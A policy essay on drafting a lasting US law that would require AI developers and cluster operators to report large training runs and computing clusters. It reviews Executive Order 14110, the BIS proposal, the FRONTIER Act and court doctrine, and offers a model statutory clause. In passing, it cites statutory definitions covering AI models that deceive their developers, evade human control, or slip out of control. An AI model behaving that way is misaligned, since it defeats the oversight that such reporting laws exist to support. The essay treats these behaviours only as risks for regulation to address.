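# Designing a lasting US law for reporting AI compute and training runs

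## How the first federal reporting duty began and ended

An AI compute reporting law requires companies to tell the government when they train a very large AI model or assemble the hardware to do it. The United States had such a requirement for about a year. President Joe Biden ordered it in October 2023, the Commerce Department sent out a mandatory questionnaire in January 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Trump could end the requirement without Congress because Congress had never voted on it.

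Several members of Congress now want to put a similar duty into a statute. A statute would be harder to remove, but Congress has passed reporting laws in other fields that courts blocked, that expired, or that officials declined to enforce. Drafters can learn from those laws and from how quickly the first duty ended.

### Training runs, clusters and how to count operations

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Over weeks or months, chips repeatedly feed text or other data through the model, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, so the natural measure of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, which people in the field call compute.

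An engineer can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the model or from the machines. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters, all active at every step, would need about 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) to learn from 17 trillion tokens. To estimate from the machines, the engineer multiplies their speed by the time they ran.

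Either way, the total depends on what counts as one operation. The basic step in this arithmetic multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which a company could count as one operation or two. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, counted it as two in the rule it proposed in 2024, in line with industry practice. The rule of thumb above does the same. A company that counted each step as one operation would report half the figure, and might place itself below a legal threshold it had crossed.

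A computing cluster carries out such a run. It consists of many AI chips in one place, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on the same model. The definition includes network speed because the chips constantly exchange partial results during training, so even many good chips could not complete the run over slow links.

Reports of compute give a government early notice, because a company knows how many chips it has set aside for a model months before there is a model to test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave narrower reasons for its proposal, because the statute it relied on concerns defense supply. It wanted to know how many American companies were building such models or could build them, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, how well the companies guarded them against cyberattack, and what a hostile state or a terrorist group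 might do with them. In announcing the proposal, BIS put safety, resistance to cyberattack and limits on misuse first.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two sets of reports.

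The first set came from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or that showed an intent to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Such companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

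- any current or planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response.

The second set covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

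Nobody can say with confidence before training whether a model will be dangerous, so Biden added compute thresholds. His order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second, which in 2023 meant tens of thousands of the best AI chips. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters reach only a fraction of their theoretical top speed, so a month is a better guess.

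Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that allows presidents to steer industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand information and reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the country's industrial base. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

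Another part of section 4.2 directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This provision relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

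On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Little about the answers is public, because section 705 forbids officials to publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

The survey was a one-time request, but Biden had asked for ongoing reports, so BIS proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. The rule would require a company to notify BIS by email if it carried out a training run or acquired a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. The quarterly deadlines would be 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven to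 answer any further questions. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

BIS kept the 10^26 line for training runs and changed most of the rest.

| | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
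| Run on mainly biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, "without sparsity" (excluding the higher speeds that chips reach by skipping zeros) |
| Network of a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single data center | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |

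Some of the changes fixed problems in Biden's order. Its interim threshold covered a model that "was trained" with more than a set amount of compute, although the order also required reports of planned training. BIS applied its threshold to runs in progress and runs a company intended to start. It also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, so that fine-tuning after the first long run would count too.

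A company could not have known from the proposed rule what it would have to disclose. The rule listed four topics for the questions that BIS would send, and the fourth was "other information" on safety, reliability or risks to national security. This wording would have let BIS update its questions as the technology changed, but also ask for almost nothing under later leadership. The agency was still asking the public how to collect and store the data, which it called extremely sensitive.

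The reporting duty would have affected few companies at first. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, and it noted that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had required. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies shared it equally.

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. In mid-November AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a tracker of AI laws, still described the rule as a proposal. BIS did not issue a final rule in the 101 days between the close of comments and the change of president.

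### What the revocation ended and what it left standing

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg) among dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda on subjects as varied as the census and offshore drilling (Federal Register, 2025). Three days later he signed a second order, on AI alone. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and a form of government control over AI development. That criticism applied to the whole of Biden's order, which ran to 36 printed pages. It is harder to sustain against the reporting duty alone if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours was anywhere near right, though an agency that wants a rule has reason to estimate low.

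The revocation immediately ended the order's instruction to the Secretary of Commerce to require reports and keep the thresholds current. It also ended the interim thresholds, which existed only in the order. BIS had asked companies its questions only once and had never issued the quarterly reporting rule, so no company had to report its next training run.

Much of the legal authority survived the revocation. Trump's order contained a standard clause preserving departments' statutory authority, so BIS could still send surveys under section 705. The Secretary of Commerce could lawfully have sent the same questionnaire again the following week. The emergency behind the cloud provisions also remained in effect, as Trump told Congress in a March 2025 letter. The government printed that letter under the title of the revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders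 and Actions* (2025).

The proposed rule also survived, though as a proposal it bound nobody. BIS had cited three sources of authority for it, the DPA, the 2012 delegation and Executive Order 14110, and only the executive order had been revoked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported in September that BIS's spring 2025 agenda still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage". That listing did not commit BIS to finishing the rule, and it may have been an oversight.

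Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the second in October and November 2025. Congress then revived the Act until 30 January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a further extension to 30 September 2026. According to the 2025 version of that paper, four provisions are exempt from expiry, but section 705, which contains the power to demand reports, is not among them and lapses with the rest.

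The stopgap spending text that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted in August included another extension of the Defense Production Act (DPA). The stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September extends various expiring programs to 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and the DPA is probably among them. A pending bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A future president who wanted to repeat Biden's method would first have to check that the DPA was in force.

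### How an order, a rule and a statute come undone

An executive order is a president's instruction to executive branch officials. A later president can revoke it by signing another order, without notice, public comment or a vote.

A final agency rule takes more work to remove. An agency makes one under a power granted by Congress, usually through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes comments, and issues a final version with reasons. To repeal the rule, it normally has to go through those steps again, and opponents can sue if the new reasons are poor. Trump's second AI order reflects this difference. In it, he told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind what they had done under Biden's order, or to propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" (Federal Register, 2025). For example, BIS had finished a different Biden-era rule, on the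 worldwide spread of advanced AI chips and models, and its repeal was still on the agency's spring 2025 agenda months after Trump took office.

A final reporting rule probably would not have saved the duty for long. BIS proposed the rule so late that any final version would have been subject to the Congressional Review Act, the 1996 law that lets Congress cancel a recent rule with simple majorities and the president's signature. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House from 20 January 2025. Even if Congress had not voted to cancel the rule, BIS could have stopped enforcing it while working on the repeal.

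Passing or repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses if he vetoes it. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 votes to end debate. These requirements make a reporting statute hard to pass, but they would also protect it from repeal.

That protection has gaps. A court can strike down the duty itself, or the clause that lets an agency fill in its details. A threshold that suits the industry in 2027 may cover the wrong companies by 2030, as training methods change and ordinary runs grow. An agency without engineers or a committed director can collect reports and never read them. A small fine won't deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Congress can let the statute expire if it has an end date, refuse to fund the agency's work, cancel the agency's rules one at a time, or repeal the statute. And a president can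 decline to enforce a valid law, as the Trump administration did with the company-ownership reports under the Corporate Transparency Act and with the law that required the sale of TikTok.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute requires anyone to report a training run or a computing cluster. The closest measure in force is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that it encourages developers of the most advanced models to give the government access 30 days before public release, down from 90 in an earlier outline. The order also forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the oversight as voluntary and notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The next president could revoke this order too, by including it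 in a list of rescinded orders.

The main reporting bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require developers of the most advanced models to report to the government and submit to audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House in the summer of 2026. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It has not become law and will lapse, like every other unfinished bill, when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In the few weeks left, the AI provisions with momentum concern chip exports, and members of both parties want to attach them to the annual defense bill.

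*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the next Congress Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. The roundup also cites a Politico story that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

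Democrats still need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. To override a veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a reporting law needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. In either case, his appointees would probably write the law's first rules and decide whether to bring its first cases.

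## Writing the duty to report into the statute

A drafter has to decide who must report, what the report contains, when it is due and who receives it. Congress can fix all four in the statute or leave some of them to an agency. Leaving them to an agency makes the bill easier to write and the law easier to update, but a company may then have no duty to report until the agency tells it what to file and where. BIS never finished its quarterly reporting rule, so there was no final rule to repeal in January 2025.

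The 2024 BIS proposal is the closest thing to a template for a notice of training runs. A Senate bill from the same year also covered data centers, chip sellers and cloud companies. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the current Congress, has the most extensive provisions on safety incidents and on companies' internal use of models.

### The BIS template and the Senate bill

The proposal in the Federal Register placed the duty on any "covered U.S. person", which BIS defined to include citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, along with its foreign branches. Universities and research centers counted as companies. This broad definition stops a laboratory from escaping the duty by organizing itself as a charity, and it does little harm because the compute threshold excludes nearly everyone.

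With only four fixed filing dates a year, a training run could finish before BIS learns of it. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run could wait until 15 July to report it, and a run just over the threshold takes about a month on a cluster just large enough to be reportable. Quarterly dates suit clusters, which take a long time to build and then stay where they are. For a training run, the deadline should depend on the day the run starts.

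BIS put an email address in the rule, so a company could have sent its first notice without waiting for the agency to build anything. But the content of the reports depended on the questions BIS chose to send afterwards.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, put more of the duties into law. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it with four colleagues on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died with the Congress. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department with power to block the release of a model that posed serious chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Four groups would have had to report to the office:

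- Owners of large data centers had to report each facility's location and the owner's name.
- Sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing had to follow know-your-customer standards (rules for checking who a buyer is) when dealing with foreign customers, and report on how they did so.
- Developers had to follow standards for red-team testing and cybersecurity and report on that.
- Anyone seeking to release a covered model had to run the office's tests on it, give written notice and hand over the results. The office could then start a review of up to 90 days.

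Biden's order had required reports of each cluster's total computing power. S. 5616 dropped that requirement, so the office would have known from the hardware reports that a site exceeded the threshold, but not by how much. An American company renting American machines would not have appeared in the cloud reports. Even for foreign customers, providers would have reported mainly on their own compliance. They would have had to name a customer only if the customer or the transaction could pose a national security risk.

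The U.S. Senate bill also did not require developers to notify the office when training began, although its definition of a developer included anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run". Developers had to give notice before release, and the bill covered only models that users in the United States could already reach.

S. 5616 set no date for any of these reports. It provided that the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue rules on timing. The reports were to go to an Under Secretary who needed Senate confirmation, so they would have had no recipient if the president nominated nobody.

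| | BIS proposal, 2024 | S. 5616, 2024 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a training run | Yes, if planned within six months | No | No |
| Report at release | No separate report | Notice and test results before release | Public report before or at release |
| Report on clusters | Anyone who acquires, develops or comes to possess one | Owner reports location and name | No |
| Chip sellers and cloud providers | No | Report on checks of foreign customers | No |
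| Safety incidents | No | No | Within 72 hours |
| Due dates | Four fixed dates a year | Left to optional rules | Some in the statute, some dependent on the agency |

### The reports in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was split into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety provisions went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

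The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Companies in each tier also owe the duties of the tiers below.

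Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and three contact people, but no information about particular models. The company renews it every year or when the facts change. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

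Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover nine topics, including the capability level at which the company considers a model dangerous, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects the model's weights. The company must follow its framework, and an outside auditor checks every year whether it did.

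Every frontier developer must publish a deployment report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any restrictions, the results of the developer's risk assessments and how much outsiders took part in them. The developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must explain the redactions and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

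Every frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened. The term covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater danger. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

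Finally, large developers must send a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months. A company can use a new model in its own research for months before any customer sees it, and neither BIS's notice nor Romney's bill provided for regular reports on that period. The drafters weakened the duty by allowing any other "reasonable schedule" that the company proposes and the Under Secretary accepts, so a friendly official could agree to one summary a year.

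### What the government would not learn

The FRONTIER Act requires no notice before a training run and no reports from data-center operators, cloud companies or chip sellers. Nobody has to report how much compute a company used, although the bill's coverage depends on that amount. The Under Secretary must review the compute threshold every two years and would have to do so without a record of how large recent runs had been.

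Registration is the closest thing to early warning about a newcomer, but it comes late, because a company qualifies only once it has started a run above the threshold and then has 90 days to file. A company that trains above the threshold but has spent less than $1 billion does not register. It must report when it releases the model and if something goes wrong. If it never releases the model and notices no incident, the government may never learn that the model exists.

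The definitions make this worse because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. The "was trained" wording also caused trouble in Biden's order. If thieves copied the weights before the run passed 10^26 operations, the developer could argue that it had no incident to report because no frontier model existed yet. To add a notice of training runs, a drafter would have to define the run separately from the finished model.

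The gap matters most for the emergency power in section 8 of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and can do so on a preliminary determination. To use that power during training, the Secretary has to know the training is happening. The independent assessors might pass on a warning, but they examine only very large developers. Otherwise the Secretary would depend on press reports, intelligence or the company.

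Reports from cluster operators would add a second source of information about training runs. Suppose a customer rents an entire cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for 60 days and averages 40% of that speed. The customer has carried out about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. If the operator reports the rental but no developer has given notice of a run, an official has a reason to call the customer.

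A mismatch between the cluster operator's report and the customer's is a reason to ask questions, but it proves nothing alone. The customer may have been running a finished model for millions of users or training several small ones, and the operator often cannot distinguish either from one large training run. The check is also weak where the developer owns the cluster, because the same company then writes both reports. A record of chip sales would help there, since the seller has no part in the run. S. 5616 covered the right companies for this purpose, but its questions were about their compliance procedures instead of how many chips they had delivered and to whom.

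A company can also divide a run among several sites. S. 5616 counted only machines in one place, so an owner with two linked buildings, each just below the reporting threshold, would not have had to report either. BIS had dropped the single-site condition and looked at the network connecting the machines, which is the better test.

One reason to leave training notices out of the statute is that a list of planned runs, with dates and locations, would be valuable to foreign spies. Another is that companies regard the timing of their next model as a trade secret. Congress can reduce both risks by keeping the notice short and limiting who sees it, and the government would already hold more revealing material under the FRONTIER Act, such as reports of stolen weights. A count of operations does not show whether a model is dangerous, but officials would know from the notice when to ask, and testers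 would have months to prepare.

Other pending bills would fill only part of the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, H.R. 9183, would require operators of AI facilities above 50 megawatts to report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A site that size can power tens of thousands of AI chips, so the reports would give a useful map of large sites. But they would cover environmental effects and wouldn't show who was training what.

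Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training, but only when they are about to release it and only under rules that the Commerce Department has yet to write.

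Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may come closer. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. A company would presumably have to describe some of its training to comply. The reported changes do not include a general notice of training runs or any report on clusters.

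### What starts each duty

A self-executing duty binds companies on a date set in the statute, or when a stated event happens, without any agency action. Other duties take effect only after an official writes a rule, builds a website or grants a license. Several duties under the FRONTIER Act depend on what the Under Secretary does, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow. Three of the rules have 180-day deadlines.

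| FRONTIER Act duty | Who owes it | What starts it | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment report | Every frontier developer | Release of a new or substantially modified model | The company still owes it |
| Published framework and yearly audit | Large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after qualifying if later | The company still owes both |
| Registration | Large developers | The same dates | Unclear, because there is no form and no fee |
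| 72-hour incident report | Every frontier developer | An incident, reported through a channel the Under Secretary must build | The company can argue that it has nowhere to report |
| Quarterly summary on internal use | Large developers | A similar channel, due within 180 days | The same |
| Independent assessment | Very large developers | One year after the first license to an assessor with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying if later | It never starts |

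The deployment report is the hardest to stall. The company publishes it on its own website, so no government office has to receive it. The bill has no general starting date, so the duty would apply from the day the president signed it. The framework is almost as hard to stall. The Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, but the bill itself lists the nine topics, so companies would have to cover them even if the Under Secretary never issued the requirements.

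The bill sets a date for registration but leaves the form of the statement and the fee to the Under Secretary. If the Under Secretary set neither, no large developer could file or pay, and the bill, read literally, would forbid them all to work on frontier models. A court would probably excuse a company that had mailed in the facts the bill lists. It would be simpler for Congress to provide that such a letter counts, and that no fee is due until the Under Secretary has set one.

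Incident reports and quarterly summaries go through confidential channels that the Under Secretary must set up within 180 days. Agencies often miss such deadlines. A lawsuit could force the Under Secretary to act, but it might take years, and the plaintiff would have to show a concrete injury from the delay. Meanwhile, a company that lost control of a model could point out that the bill requires it to report "through the mechanism" and that no mechanism exists. The duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours would still apply, because companies can already contact the police and the FBI.

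The independent assessment is the easiest duty to stop. Very large developers must hire an independent verification organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The yearly audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework, which may be a poor one. But the assessment duty doesn't start until one year after the Under Secretary "first licenses" an organization able to do the work. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a license. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must also find every element of the applicant's plan adequate, and could easily withhold that finding.

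An official who licensed nobody would suspend the twice-yearly reports, the developers' replies and the assessors' duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. The official would not have to repeal a rule or defend a decision in public, although a rejected applicant could sue. Congress would find out, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its investigative arm, must count the licensed organizations every year, but the count would not start the assessments.

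The statute could solve this by requiring the first assessment 18 months after enactment. If no licensed organization were available by then, the company would have to hire an organization that met the bill's existing conditions for the yearly auditor: demonstrated competence, staff or contractors with expertise in frontier model safety, and no financial interest on either side. The licensing rules could raise that standard later.

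The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports under rules that the Under Secretary "may", but need not, write. A state attorney general can sue over a missing report only after opting in, so if the Under Secretary never writes the rules, federal officials could be the only enforcers.

Smaller errors can cause trouble too. The version dated 22 July numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but later clauses cite them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer depends on a "subsection (l)" that does not exist. A judge would probably read this as the twelfth definition, which covers frontier models, because *l* is the twelfth letter, but a company facing a penalty would still raise the error.

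### A model clause

Added to a bill of this kind, the clause below would require a notice of training runs and a report on clusters. Other sections of the statute would define "covered training run" and "covered computing cluster" and set the thresholds.

> (a) Training runs. Beginning 90 days after the date of enactment of this Act, a covered developer shall file a notice at least 30 days before it starts a covered training run. If a run is already under way on that date, or if a developer learns that a smaller run will exceed the compute threshold, the developer shall file within 10 days. (b) Clusters. Beginning on the same date, each person that operates a covered computing cluster shall file a report within 15 days after the end of each calendar quarter. (c) Contents. A notice under (a) shall state the developer's name and a responsible officer; expected start and end dates; the planned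 number of operations and how they are counted; and the location and operator of each cluster the developer will use. A report under (b) shall state the cluster's location and owner; the number and type of its chips; its theoretical maximum speed; and the name of each customer that used more than one-tenth of its capacity during the quarter. (d) Recipient. Each person shall file with the Under Secretary. If nobody holds that office or is acting in it, or if the Under Secretary has not published a working method of filing, the person shall file with the Government Accountability Office, which shall store the filing securely and forward it once the Under Secretary has published a working method. (e) Effect without rules. This section applies whether or not any agency has issued a rule, form or guidance. Section 3512 of title 44, United States Code, does not apply to filings under this section.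 (f) Confidentiality. Filings under this section are exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code.

Subsection (a) counts from enactment because a president could postpone the duty indefinitely if the date depended on a final rule or an appointment. Ninety days is short but workable, because BIS sent out its whole questionnaire 88 days after Biden signed his order, and these notices contain only facts that a company already has. The 30-day notice before a run covers runs that start between quarterly dates. The 10-day rule covers runs in progress and models that cross the threshold during later fine-tuning, when the developer may not have expected to have to report.

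Subsection (b) puts the duty on the operator because the operator knows who used the machines, whereas the owner may be an investment fund that leases out the building. The one-tenth threshold is a guess at what would catch large runs without listing every small customer, and a drafter should test it on real usage data. A developer that operates its own cluster would file both documents, and for those companies Congress might add a yearly report on deliveries from the chip sellers.

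Subsection (c) lists the default contents of the notice, so a company can learn what to report from the statute itself, and an official cannot nullify the duty by sending no questions. The list includes the counting method because the choice of method can halve the reported total. It leaves out test results and security plans, which take judgment to describe, would need rules on format and detail, and could delay the whole notice. Those belong in separate duties, like the FRONTIER Act's framework and deployment report. If Congress wants to let the agency expand the list later, the statute should allow additions but not removals.

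Subsection (d) makes the GAO the fallback recipient. The GAO belongs to Congress, so a president cannot stop it from accepting filings, and the FRONTIER Act already gives it a task. Lobbyists file their disclosures with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate, which is a precedent for companies reporting to Congress's own officers. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give the head of the GAO power to execute the law, so the clause lets the office only store and forward filings, not judge them or punish a company for a late one. The fallback applies only when the normal route is missing, so it would not apply if an Under Secretary accepted filings but ignored them.

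Subsection (e) refers to section 3512 to prevent companies from using the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 to avoid penalties for not reporting. Under that Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a current control number from the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's staff. BIS planned to use a number it already had for its industrial surveys. Courts have generally refused to apply the Act's protection to duties that Congress itself imposed, notably in tax cases, but without subsection (e) a company could still try to claim it if the White House let a number lapse.

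Subsection (f) corrects an omission in the FRONTIER Act, which exempts the independent assessors' reports from public records requests but has no such exemption for incident reports or quarterly summaries. Without subsection (f), companies would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, which they might have to defend case by case. Since 2009, a new statute that exempts records from disclosure has had to cite paragraph (b)(3) of the Freedom of Information Act specifically, so subsection (f) cites it.

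## Drafting delegations that survive in court

The model clause for training-run notices would work without any agency rule, but rules would still be useful because the right way to count operations will change as training does. Congress can let an agency decide how to count them through a delegation, a clause that lets officials fill in or change part of a law. But companies can challenge every rule made under a delegation, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has made several of those challenges easier to win.

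### How a challenge would run

If the Commerce Department issued a final rule on what a training-run notice must contain, a developer that objected, or more likely a trade association acting for several, would sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them. It would file in a federal district court it expected to be sympathetic and ask for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the rule until the judge decided the case. To get one, it would have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm while it waited. The cost of filling in a form rarely counts as irreparable harm, but exposure of trade secrets and forced speech can.

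The association's lawyers would argue that the statute does not give the agency this power. They would say that a subject this important requires clear text or, if the text is clear, that Congress has handed over too much of its own authority. They would also argue that the First Amendment prevents the government from forcing companies to speak. Any one of these arguments could be enough to win. The lawyers would probably add that the agency gave poor reasons or ignored important comments, and only careful work by the agency can answer that objection.

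If Congress writes out a duty in full, only the First Amendment argument still applies, because the others are objections to an agency's choices. The statute should therefore set out the core of the duty and delegate what Congress cannot settle in advance.

### Judges now read the statute for themselves

For forty years judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice named after the 1984 *Chevron* case. The Supreme Court ended it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They can still give weight to the agency's view, especially if the agency knows the subject well and has been consistent.

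Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on a model's first long training run. It then uses 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the company adjusts its parameters according to the results. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but neither stage does alone. If the law covers "large training runs" without defining the term or authorizing an agency to define it, a judge decides whether this was one run or two. Before 2024, the judge would have had to accept the agency's answer if it was reasonable.

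The Court left Congress free to give such decisions to an agency openly. A statute may tell the agency to define a particular term, to fill in the details of a scheme, or to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then checks that the agency stayed within the grant and explained itself sensibly. An instruction to "collect information on large training runs" would not clearly do this. The following clause would:

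> The Under Secretary shall by regulation define the term "operation" and prescribe a method for counting the operations in a training run. The method shall count all computation that adjusts the model's parameters. The Under Secretary may decide whether it also counts computation that generates training data.

The first sentence expressly delegates a definition. The second stops a later official from using that power to leave out reinforcement learning.

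The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold. But it does not specify whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two, and it does not clearly let the Under Secretary decide, so a judge would have to.

### Big programs need clear words

An agency that bases a big new program on an old or general statute faces a stricter test. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar under a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act. The Court held that an agency must show clear authorization from Congress to decide "major questions", meaning those of great economic and political significance.

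In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had used the Act to impose tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. His lawyers relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. The majority noted that the Act's list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties, and that when Congress delegates tariff powers, it does so expressly and with limits.

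The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it and rejected any exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the majority as sharply divided. The doctrine probably still has majority support, since the three dissenters joined the *West Virginia* opinion. A drafter can satisfy both groups by naming the power in plain words.

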